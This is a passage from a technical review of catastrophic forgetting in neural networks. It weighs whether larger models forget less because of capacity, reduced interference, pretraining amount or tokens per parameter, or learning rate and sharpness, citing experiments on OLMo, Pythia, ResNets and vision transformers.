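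Whether the model keeps the rare feature depends on the utility of the common feature it would replace. A batch of rare examples tilts one of the encoder's directions slightly towards the rare feature and away from a common one. At width 2, the weakest common feature the model holds is B. Its utility of 0.45 is higher than the rare feature's 0.1, so training restores B. At width 3, the weakest is C, with a utility of 0.045, so the rare feature replaces it and stays. The critical width, here 3, is the smallest at which the weakest common feature the model holds has no more utility than the rare one.

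The wider model also forgets more slowly. Huang and colleagues calculate that when a single neuron has tilted slightly towards a rare task, each step on the common task shrinks the tilt by a constant factor. If the displaced common feature has strength $\lambda$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, about $e^{-2\eta\lambda G}$ of the tilt survives $G$ common steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps between rare batches, 37% survives at width 2, where the displaced feature is B, and 90% at width 3, where it is C. The wider model can therefore build on what it learned from earlier rare batches, while the narrow one loses most of it before the next.

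Interference in this model still arises because old and new information compete for places, so the model isn't a complete alternative to the capacity view. It adds an explanation of which information is lost when places run short, and how fast.

### Tests on rare tasks

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on mixtures of 32 regression tasks. In the simplest version, with one feature per task, a model of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most common tasks. In the fuller version, training for a million steps instead of 100,000 didn't help narrow models learn the tasks they had missed.

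To isolate forgetting, they then withheld a rare task for 64 to 1,280 steps at a time, and put enough examples of it into one batch afterward to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned the task from each of these batches, then forgot it while training on the common tasks. Wide models kept much of what they had learned and added to it from the next such batch.

These results help to separate forgetting from a rival explanation. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. For a given mixture, models below a certain size could recall almost nothing from the biographies, while models somewhat above it recalled more than 60% of the facts. Extra training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still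 had near-zero accuracy after a 512-billion-token run in which it saw each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack. The model does best by storing whatever reduces the total loss most per unit of space, which for a small model is the web text.

This is nearly the same rule as Huang and colleagues' ranking by utility. But in their experiments, longer gaps between rare examples made learning worse. If only the best allocation mattered, it would make no difference whether the same number of rare examples came evenly or in bursts, so retention between exposures does seem to matter. Part of the effect could come from the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). It limits the size of each step, so one batch full of rare examples may teach less than many batches with a few each. That wouldn't explain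 why, during the gaps, the narrow models lost what they had learned.

Huang and colleagues also trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the OLMo architecture from the Allen Institute for AI. All five had the same peak learning rate and saw the same pretraining text in the same order. The researchers inserted two artificial tasks into this text. In one, they gave 100 randomly chosen tokens a hidden order, and the model had to learn which of two tokens came first. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model could do well on them only by working out the order.

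When each batch of 4.2 million tokens contained 10 to 100 examples of the inserted task, models of different sizes with equal loss on general text had about equal loss on the task. With one example per batch, the small models followed this pattern at first, but one after another they departed from it and their loss on the task levelled off. Inserting 100 examples at once every 100 batches gave a higher loss than inserting one in every batch.

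The most direct evidence of interference comes from gradients. In three of the models, Huang and colleagues took the neurons most involved in the rare ordering task and measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would best improve the task. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Training on ordinary text therefore changed the small model along the direction that mattered for the task, but hardly did so in the large model.

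However, the small model's average cosine of 0.10 does not fit this view well, because it is positive. By the approximation above, training on ordinary text lowers the loss on the rare task when the cosine is positive and raises it only when the cosine is negative. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to random collisions, and the cosine did fluctuate widely from batch to batch, so some batches may well have done damage. But the positive average is better evidence that the two kinds of training share parameters than that one undoes the other.

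Some of the difference in overlap is also expected from geometry. Two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.07 in 192 dimensions, the width of the 20-million-parameter model, and about 0.02 in 2,048, the width of the larger one. This would be a benefit of size, but it requires no special ability to keep tasks apart. The smaller model was also trained on about 45 times as many tokens per parameter, which confounds the comparison. Pretraining might make internal representations more orthogonal (closer to right angles), in which case size would not be the only reason for the lower overlap.

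### How long injected text lasts

Other researchers have inserted text or facts into a training run and tracked how quickly the model forgets them. In 2022, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues did this in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, which studied models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They paused training on a 103-million-token collection of Wikipedia articles, trained the model once on a separate set of text, and then resumed. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction. Accuracy on the inserted text dropped quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger models.

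Tirumala and colleagues concluded that larger models forget less. But they measured the lowest accuracy reached after the insertion, which includes every token the model could have guessed without seeing the text, and larger models guess more of those tokens correctly. The loss on the inserted text also kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, so the models were still forgetting.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) avoided the first problem by measuring the share of the improvement that the models retained. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented people, places and events. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After each appearance, the model's log-probability for the facts jumped and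 then fell.

The surviving share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A decay constant of 0.25 means the model lost a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. The table gives the results for sentences the model had seen in training, along with the amount of further training that would erase the whole gain if this trend continued.

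| Pretraining so far, and form of the repeats | Decay constant, 1B | Decay constant, 7B | Tokens until the gain is gone, 1B | Tokens until the gain is gone, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens, word for word | 0.24 | 0.25 | 40 billion | 105 billion |
| 500 billion tokens, paraphrased | 0.26 | 0.21 | 13 billion | 234 billion |
| 1.5 trillion tokens, word for word | 0.24 | 0.20 | 60 billion | 390 billion |
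| 1.5 trillion tokens, paraphrased | 0.22 | 0.18 | 54 billion | 1,150 billion |

The decay constants are similar, but the projected lifetimes are several times longer for the larger model. These projections exaggerate the difference, because Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, and on a logarithmic scale a small gap in retention becomes a large gap in time. In the first row, the fitted lines imply that after 6 billion tokens the 7-billion-parameter model still had about 30% of its gain and the 1-billion-parameter model about 19%.

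Even this modest advantage might not come from size. At the later checkpoint, OLMo's pretraining schedule gives the smaller model a learning rate of 0.00023 and the larger one 0.00010. Chang and colleagues found that a lower learning rate explained why the 7-billion-parameter model forgot more slowly late in pretraining. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 passages to 128, the projected lifetimes of facts fell by a factor of dozens. Developers often update models with small batches, so facts may disappear faster in an update than these figures suggest.

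The larger model also gained more from each exposure, even at the same learning rate. If two models lose the same share of what they gained, the one that gained more will remember more, so it is hard to learn much about forgetting from tests at the end of training. In *Hubble*, for example, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining of 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models up to 256 times each. The larger model memorised more of everything and needed fewer repeats, but it may just have learned more each time. Wei and colleagues also studied forgetting directly by inserting the text only in certain parts of pretraining. Text that appeared only in the first quarter left no measurable trace at the end. They used only 1-billion-parameter models for this experiment, so it can't show whether larger ones would have kept more.

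One result doesn't fit easily with the idea that larger models can simply take in more. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) describes models trained on 58 billion tokens, with inserted facts repeated between 10 and 10,000 times. Recall improved up to a certain number of repetitions and then collapsed, eventually falling below the score of models that had never seen the facts. Recall peaked at fewer repetitions in larger models. Faster learning per exposure would explain the earlier peak, but greater capacity should have made larger models more tolerant of the extra repetitions.

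### From rare tasks to updates

In an update without replay, old knowledge is like the rare task, except that the old data never comes back. According to *FOGO*, forgetting in ordinary training can be short-lived because later batches may return to the neglected data. Without replay, the share of old data is zero, so the right-hand side of the condition above is also zero, and any conflict between the gradients raises the old loss.

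This changes what the theory of Huang and colleagues implies. During pretraining, a feature's frequency protects it. During an update, only its frequency in the new data counts, so an old feature that the new data never uses has a utility of zero, however common it used to be. If the model of width 3 in the example, which holds A, B and the rare feature, now trains only on the common task, C will eventually displace the rare feature. If the direction that holds the rare feature starts tilted half a degree towards C, the replacement is half complete after about 4,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A model of width 4 has room for all four features and never loses any.

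In this model, extra width therefore only delays the loss of old features unless it makes enough room for all the old and new features together. Permanent protection is thus explained by the capacity view again. The delay could still matter a great deal in practice, since many updates last only a few thousand steps.

Real networks can also suffer the kind of interference in the two-weight example, where there was room for both answers but training missed the solution. Replay fixes this, because gradient descent will eventually reach (1, −1) if the old example appears in the mix even rarely. This may be why Bethune and colleagues found that 1% replay prevented so much forgetting. Marek and colleagues similarly conclude that forgetting comes from drift on the pretraining data and is avoidable if the model has enough capacity.

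How much survives also depends on the kind of training that follows. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion parameters. They replaced a small part of the text with documents chosen by coin flip and compared the result with the original model, which had otherwise seen the same data. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of this stage. But when the researchers put both models through the full post-training recipe, which teaches a model to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents survived. Post-training is an update, so a finished model can keep most of a small effect through a long update. The early documents were at a disadvantage because they were followed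 by a higher learning rate and more training on general text.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested finished models with very small updates. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts in sequence, for example that a certain metal melts when cooled. When they trained each fact by repeating the same statement, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it correctly answered 46%.

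A lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation for this forgetting. Twenty sentences contain perhaps a few thousand bits, and a model of this size can store at least 8 billion. The varied examples contained more text yet caused far less forgetting, which is also evidence against the possible objection that Qwen3 models are already full after 36 trillion tokens of pretraining and must overwrite something to learn anything new. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing separately whether to use varied examples for the first fact and for the later ones. Using them for the later facts raised retention of the first by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference.

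If interference between updates causes forgetting, keeping the updates apart should reduce it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that pushed each new set of weights towards right angles with the earlier ones. The penalty cut their measure of overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on the earlier facts only rose from 44.4% to 46.7%, too small a change to count as an improvement. This is weak evidence against interference, because the overlap was already tiny. The penalty also separated the updates only in the inputs they respond to, and updates that respond to different inputs can still change the same answer.

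The model kept much of what it seemed to have lost, and later training had mostly taken away its ability to use the facts in answers. In 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, the statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it.

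## The view that pretraining, and not size alone, gives the protection

Both explanations so far attribute the protection to the larger network itself, which has either more room or less overlap between old and new information. But larger models usually also get more pretraining compute, and often more data, and these could be what protects them. Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from the study that made the size effect widely known. In later experiments on language models, however, more pretraining sometimes made the models forget more.

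### Image classifiers with and without pretraining

Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained three vision transformers, which read an image as a grid of small patches, and five ResNets, an older design that slides small filters across the image. The transformers had 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters and the ResNets 14 to 62.6 million. Each network was trained for 90 passes through ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled images in 26,000 categories. The researchers then trained each network for 500 steps to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and for another 500 to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with a separate output layer for each task. They repeated the second task at several learning rates and plotted the forgetting frontier.

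The smallest transformer lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and the largest lost less than half a point. In earlier work on similar tasks, a small ResNet lost nearly 40 points without replay and about 5 with it.

Larger networks also did better on six other pairs of tasks, which used clip art and photographs of pets, flowers, birds, cars and house numbers. According to the fitted power laws, doubling the number of parameters cut the lowest average error on a pair of tasks by between 19% (transformers on house numbers) and 65% (ResNets on flowers). But that average depends on how well a network can learn the tasks as well as on how much it forgets. On the original pair, the largest transformer could reach 99.4% accuracy on the first task, and the smallest only 95.3%.

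In the most important control, Ramasesh and colleagues compared pretrained ResNets with ResNets of the same size that started the first task from random parameters. They stopped training the pretrained networks on that task early, so that each was only as accurate as its from-scratch counterpart. The pretrained networks still forgot far less. Larger pretrained networks also forgot less than smaller ones, while the from-scratch networks forgot about equally at every size.

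Larger networks trained from scratch didn't forget less, which is hard to explain if spare capacity alone protects a network. Each task has 25,000 training images in five categories, so its labels contain at most 58,000 bits. The smallest ResNet could store 28 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, though that figure comes from language models and is only a rough guide. Every network trained from scratch therefore had ample spare capacity.

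The control has some limits. The ResNets grew only in depth, while Goldfarb and Hand found less forgetting when they widened networks trained from scratch. In the control, the networks trained from scratch also ran for 15,000 steps per task, 30 times as long as the pretrained ones. The control doesn't cover vision transformers, because one trained from scratch couldn't get above 75% on the first task.

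Pretraining may make larger networks forget less by giving them better features, the internal measurements a network uses to make predictions. Ramasesh and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a new output layer on the first task. The smallest transformer reached 77% accuracy this way and the largest 95%. The largest could therefore learn the task with much less change to its existing parameters. If the same is true of the second task, the same images gave the largest network less new information than the smallest.

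### Overlap between classes

To look for a mechanism, Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much the features of different image classes overlap. For two classes, they took the average squared inner product between a feature vector from one and a feature vector from the other, and divided it by the equivalent average within the classes. A value of 0 means the classes' features are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same directions in the same proportions. For classes from different tasks, the average overlap in a 101-layer ResNet was 0.907 when it was trained from scratch and 0.466 when it was pretrained. Overlap fell with size in the pretrained networks, but showed no clear trend in those trained from scratch.

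This supports the interference view but gives pretraining a role in it, since extra size separated the classes only in pretrained networks. It is less certain that this separation reduces forgetting. Ramasesh's earlier work found that forgetting is worst at intermediate overlap and mildest near zero, so a fall in overlap from 0.907 to 0.466 could in principle make forgetting worse. Ramasesh and colleagues suggest lower overlap only as a partial explanation.

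### More steps and more images

If pretraining gives the protection, more pretraining should give more protection, and in these experiments it did. Ramasesh and colleagues tested copies of the middle transformer saved after 50,000 to 250,000 pretraining steps, and the frontier improved as pretraining went on. They found no network or pair of tasks for which longer pretraining made the frontier worse. Pretraining on more images also helped, although a transformer pretrained on a sixteenth of the collection lost only about 3 points. They didn't match accuracy on the first task in these experiments, so some of the improvement may reflect higher starting accuracy.

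All the networks were trained on the same images, so the largest transformer, with 15 times the parameters of the smallest, also used about 15 times the compute. The from-scratch control is good evidence that extra depth without pretraining gives little protection. But it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of compute in pretrained networks.

The networks that barely forgot the first task still forgot a good deal of what they had learned in pretraining. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet-21k before and after training on one of the small datasets.

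| Network | Parameters | Before | After animals and vehicles | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Smallest transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Middle transformer | 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Largest transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

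The larger networks kept more here too, but even the largest transformer lost more than a third of its pretraining accuracy when it learned to read house numbers. (The old output layer presumably stayed fixed while the layers beneath it changed, so a little retraining of that layer might recover some of the loss.)

### Language models that forget more after longer pretraining

In language models, more pretraining can have the opposite effect, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They updated checkpoints of OLMo-1B on 180,000 instructions and responses, trying seven learning rates for each checkpoint and keeping the one that gave the best results on the new task. Before the update, the checkpoint with 3 trillion pretraining tokens was better than the one with 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions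 and about 2% worse on general benchmarks such as ARC, a set of science questions. It had dropped to the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion pretraining tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Their size may have protected them, but the results fit a threshold in pretraining tokens per parameter equally well. At 3 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model has had about 430 per parameter, and it would need 17.5 trillion to reach 2,500. OLMo-1B showed no decline at 430 per parameter either.

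A model with 7 billion parameters does show the problem when the update is harsher. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo checkpoints of both sizes on biomedical abstracts and inserted invented facts into the text. They mainly used a learning rate of 0.0004, twice the highest rate that Springer and colleagues used for instructions. At both sizes, later checkpoints learned less about the inserted facts and lost more accuracy on six general benchmarks. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining tended to give the best final results.

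Kim and colleagues attribute this to how widely a model spreads its use of stored information. Some layers of a transformer produce a weighted sum of "memory vectors", and the weights affect how much each vector changes in training. As pretraining went on, the models concentrated the weight on fewer vectors, so an update would keep overwriting the same ones. To test this, they amplified the least active half of the vectors in a final checkpoint. The model then generally learned more and forgot less, although it still did worse than the halfway checkpoint. This is some evidence of interference, because amplification let the final checkpoint use parts of the network that had been nearly idle.

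The checkpoints in these tests came from single pretraining runs in which the learning rate gradually fell, so a later checkpoint had been trained on more tokens and also had a lower rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute overtraining to the falling rate, but acknowledge that they can't establish causation.

Springer and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. Every run ended with a learning rate of zero. They then updated each model on ten small datasets and measured the damage in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. At a fixed learning rate, the update moved the parameters by roughly the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, but perplexity on web text rose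 more in models with more pretraining. Perplexity understates this difference, because models with more pretraining start with a lower loss, and the same rise in loss then produces a smaller rise in perplexity.

Choosing the best learning rate for the new task only sometimes solved the problem. Springer and colleagues highlight six datasets for the 30-million-parameter model. For four of them (mathematics problems, Python code, film reviews and a test of logical inference), longer pretraining eventually made the model worse on web text after training on the new task. A lower rate could delay the decline, but the model then learned the new task less well.

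### Damage without new information

An update teaches the model something new and also moves its parameters away from where pretraining left them. Springer and colleagues isolated the effect of moving the parameters by replacing the update with random noise. They added a random number to every parameter, scaled to the spread of values in that layer before pretraining, so that models received the same disturbance however long they had been pretrained. For a given amount of noise, perplexity rose more in models with more pretraining. With enough noise, this extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining, and the longest-trained models ended up worse than models trained on fewer tokens.

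Random noise contains no new content that needs space and no new task that could conflict with the old ones, so the damage it does can't come from new information displacing old. If a small, heavily pretrained model forgets more than a large one in a real update, this fragility may explain part of the difference.

Springer and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simple linear network made of two layers, each a $d \times d$ table of parameters. Pretraining learns the features of the task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes an error of $\sigma^2$. But the feature now depends on parameters that noise can distort, and noise of variance $\gamma^2$ adds an expected error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. In the idealised case, learning the feature changes the error after noise by

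$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

Suppose $d$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, so that $2d\gamma^2$ is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the error after noise by 15, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Once the network has learned the features stronger than 2, further pretraining therefore lowers its error before noise is added but raises its error afterward.

A real update in this linear network moves each learned feature from its old strength towards the strength the new task needs. A feature that pretraining never reached stays at zero, so longer pretraining leads to more forgetting partly because there is more to forget. It leaves the network worse overall only if the new task needs the late features much more strongly than the old task did (more than twice as strongly, if the update fully reaches the new strengths).

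Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer bits to save memory, which also disturbs the model without teaching it anything. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, did this to models with 30 to 220 million parameters, pretrained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. For a given model size, the loss from rounding increased with the amount of pretraining text. For a given amount of text, it was smaller in larger models. They fitted

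$$\text{rise in loss} \propto \frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}},$$

where $D$ is now the number of pretraining tokens and $N$ the number of parameters. The two exponents came out similar, so the damage depends approximately on pretraining tokens per parameter. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the pretraining text would be about as fragile as the smaller one. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same growth with pretraining in the Pythia models, with an exponent of about 0.53 for tokens. At that rate, ten times the tokens makes rounding about 3.4 times as harmful.

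Capacity could still play a role. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models pack more information into their parameters as they train on more data, which would make any disturbance more harmful. Marek and colleagues also attribute the extra forgetting of overtrained models to saturation. The noise test rules out new information displacing old information as the cause, but a model could still be fragile because it is nearly full.

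### Why the two studies disagree

Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether a network remembered a small task it had learned after pretraining, while Springer and colleagues tested whether a model kept what it had learned in pretraining itself. Longer pretraining could help a network keep the small task while making its pretraining knowledge more fragile. Ramasesh and colleagues did measure the loss of pretraining accuracy, but they don't report how it varied with the length of pretraining. Measuring this on their checkpoints would settle whether the studies conflict.

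The similarity of the tasks probably matters too. Airplanes, birds and dogs resemble many of the pictures in ImageNet-21k, so better pretraining prepares a network for both tasks, and the network needs to change less to learn the second. In Springer and colleagues' linear network, the harm appears when the new task differs enough from the old one. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because larger networks also forgot less on house numbers, which are unlike most of the pretraining images.

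The researchers also chose the update's learning rate differently. A forgetting frontier uses the learning rate at which each checkpoint learns the new data with the least forgetting. Springer and colleagues either fixed the rate or chose the best one for the new task, which can cause more forgetting than necessary. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this explained the result. They pretrained language models with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, updated them at many learning rates, and compared the least forgetting at the same loss on the new data. Models trained with the standard method still became more fragile as pretraining went on, so the choice of learning rate for the update doesn't explain the disagreement.

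Watts and colleagues also found that long pretraining doesn't always cause this harm. They repeated the runs with a training method that favors parameter values where small changes have little effect on the loss. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, an update on computer code raised a 60-million-parameter model's loss on the old data by 0.1 nats, compared with 0.5 under standard training. Models trained this way kept improving with more pretraining, so the number of tokens per parameter can't be the full cause of the fragility.

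No experiment has established how many text tokens an image is equivalent to, so it is hard to compare how intensively the two groups pretrained their models. The middle vision transformer had seen about 10 labelled images per parameter at the first checkpoint and 52 at the last. OLMo-1B had seen 2,300 to 3,000 tokens per parameter in the range where it got worse. If one label counts as one token, since each is one thing to predict, the image networks never came close to that range. But each image also consists of 196 patches, and the transformer went from about 2,000 to 10,000 patches per parameter, well past the point where OLMo-1B declined. The label count seems to me the better measure of how much the network had to learn.

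The last possibility is that vision and language differ. Ramasesh and colleagues trained language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best joint performance on the two again improved with size. But they varied the length of pretraining only for image networks, so we can't tell from this test whether longer pretraining would have made the language models better or worse.

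### Comparing a small overtrained model with a large one

If a 1-billion-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter model are both pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, three differences could make the larger one forget less after the same update. It has more capacity. Its pretraining also used ten times the compute, which may have given it better features. And it was trained on only 300 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model was trained on 3,000, a level at which OLMo-1B was already getting worse. Comparing the two models therefore probably exaggerates how much protection comes from size itself.

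Fragility alone could explain a large gap in forgetting. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had about 75 times as many pretraining tokens per parameter as the 12-billion-parameter one. If the exponent of 0.53 applied across that whole ratio, rounding would do about ten times as much damage to the smaller model, even without any new information. An update isn't the same as rounding, so this only roughly indicates the scale. Han and colleagues, who found that the largest Pythia models forgot least, point instead to the ratio of update size to model size, and call those models "underfed" because the update was so small for them.

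Pretraining the 1-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens instead would give both models 300 tokens per parameter. If most of the gap in forgetting disappeared, overtraining of the small model would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, it could come from the larger model's greater capacity or from its additional 2.7 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Matching the models by their loss before the update doesn't solve the problem either. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less even when all the models had the same pretraining loss. But a larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, so at equal loss the smaller model is even more overtrained relative to the larger one than if both had been trained on the same text.

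## The view that learning rate and sharpness decide how much is lost

How much a model forgets in an update depends on how far the update moves its parameters and how steeply the loss on old data rises along the way. The learning rate affects both. Developers usually train large and small models at different learning rates, so part of the difference in forgetting may come from the learning rate rather than size.

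### The curvature approximation

Suppose an update changes a model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$. If the change is small, the old loss becomes approximately

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + g \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the old loss, and $H$, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each entry of that gradient changes as each parameter moves. Watts and colleagues argue that long pretraining leaves the gradient small, because training has already followed it downhill. The last term then dominates:

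$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the distance moved and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the move.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the old loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. An update that moves the first parameter by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 0.1² × 10 = 0.05 nats. Doubling the curvature to 20 would double the rise to 0.10 nats. Doubling the distance to 0.2 instead would quadruple the rise to 0.20 nats, because the distance is squared. An update that moved only the second parameter by 0.1 would raise the old loss by just 0.0005 nats.

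A larger model may forget less because it moves less to learn the same material, because its old loss is flatter on average, or because its updates run along flatter directions. The last possibility restates the interference view, since the old loss is flat in any direction that hardly affects old predictions. The formula is therefore compatible with every explanation so far. The optimisation view adds the claim that training settings largely determine the distance and the curvature, whatever the model's size.

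### Larger steps, more forgetting

In linear regression, the learning rate of an update doesn't affect forgetting, because gradient descent ends at the same weights at any rate low enough to be stable. Rofin and colleagues found that the rate does matter in language models. They updated four 1-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on chatbot replies that people had preferred, using a range of constant learning rates. At the same training loss on the replies, models trained at higher rates did worse on six multiple-choice tests of general ability.

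Rofin and colleagues also measured the average angle between the main directions of a model's internal representations before and after the update. Higher learning rates rotated these directions more, again at the same training loss. To find out why, they examined points partway along each of the first 100 steps in the OLMo models. Along each step, the angle grew in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss on the new data fell more and more slowly.

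Suppose that a step of size $s$ turns the representations by $s$ degrees and lowers the loss on the new data by $s - s^2/2$. Steps of 0.2 then turn the representations by 1.1 degrees for each unit of loss they remove, while steps of 1 turn them by 2 degrees. A model that takes larger steps therefore turns its representations further to reach the same loss.

Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the parameter change can't alone explain the gap in forgetting, because all the models reached the same loss. But two models can reach the same loss after moving different distances. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report how far a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model moved when trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. It moved 0.25 at a learning rate of 0.000003 and 3.14 at 0.00001, so a rate 3.3 times as high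 multiplied the squared distance by about 158. They didn't match the runs by loss, so this doesn't settle the point, but distance could explain much of the learning-rate effect.

The comparison also uses loss on the replies the models trained on. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say how to balance forgetting against performance on new replies.

### Why a lower pretraining rate can leave a model sharper

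The learning rate of an update affects how far the model moves, and the learning rate of pretraining can affect how sharp the model is beforehand. Along a direction with curvature $h$, a step of gradient descent at rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is 100 and $\eta$ is 0.03, the factor is −2, so the model overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. It can't settle anywhere with a curvature above $2/\eta$. Networks often become sharper during training until they reach roughly this ceiling, which researchers call the edge of stability. Lowering the rate raises the ceiling and lets the model become sharper still. (Adam, the family of optimizers behind most language models, has a different ceiling, but it also rises as the rate falls.)

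Rofin and colleagues use this to explain why longer pretraining can make a model forget more. They measured sharpness in checkpoints from five models by adding a little random noise to the parameters and seeing how much the predictions changed. The developers of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, and sharpness stayed flat. When they lowered the rate at the end, sharpness rose steeply. Rofin and colleagues then updated the SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each. Forgetting and the rotation of the representations both jumped at the point in pretraining where sharpness had risen.

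Rofin and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They tried to test for a causal link by resuming SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. The test failed, as sharpness followed much the same path in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute for the original training data disturbed them. Changes in data could also have contributed to the original jump, because developers often change the mix of text when they lower the rate for the last time, as OLMo 2's developers did.

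Separate measurements provide better evidence for the link between learning rate and sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, trained small transformers at three learning rates. In each case, sharpness held steady while the rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. They also found that sharpness in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model dropped early in pretraining, then climbed for the rest of it as the learning rate gradually declined.

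A falling learning rate probably doesn't fully explain overtraining, though. The small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained all ended at a rate of zero, and the ones with more pretraining were still more fragile. But a longer run with a gradual schedule spends more steps at low rates, so the model may have had more time to sharpen.

### Making models flatter on purpose

Watts and colleagues tested the role of sharpness by changing how they pretrained otherwise similar models. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization, moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This steers training away from parameters where small changes would sharply raise the loss, but roughly doubles the compute per step. The method reduced forgetting by 80% in the 60-million-parameter model after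 an update on code. With 800 pretraining tokens per parameter at each size, the advantage was at least as large at 60 million and 150 million parameters as at 20 million.

Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also steadily improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting, even at ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. A shorter final decline in the learning rate helped too. Pretraining loss was lowest when the decline took up 20% of training, but the trade-off was best at 5%, the shortest decline tested. Because these runs differed only in their learning rate schedules, they provide the kind of causal evidence that Rofin and colleagues lacked.

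Sharpness-aware minimization can also reduce forgetting when it is added late in pretraining. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the method to train it on another 50 billion. They gave a copy standard training on the same text. Before any updates, the flatter model averaged slightly lower on general benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. When both models were updated to the same loss on the new data, the flatter one forgot 31% less after training on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less after another and 35% less after general instructions. It showed no reduction in forgetting after an update on music data, and Watts and colleagues don't know why.

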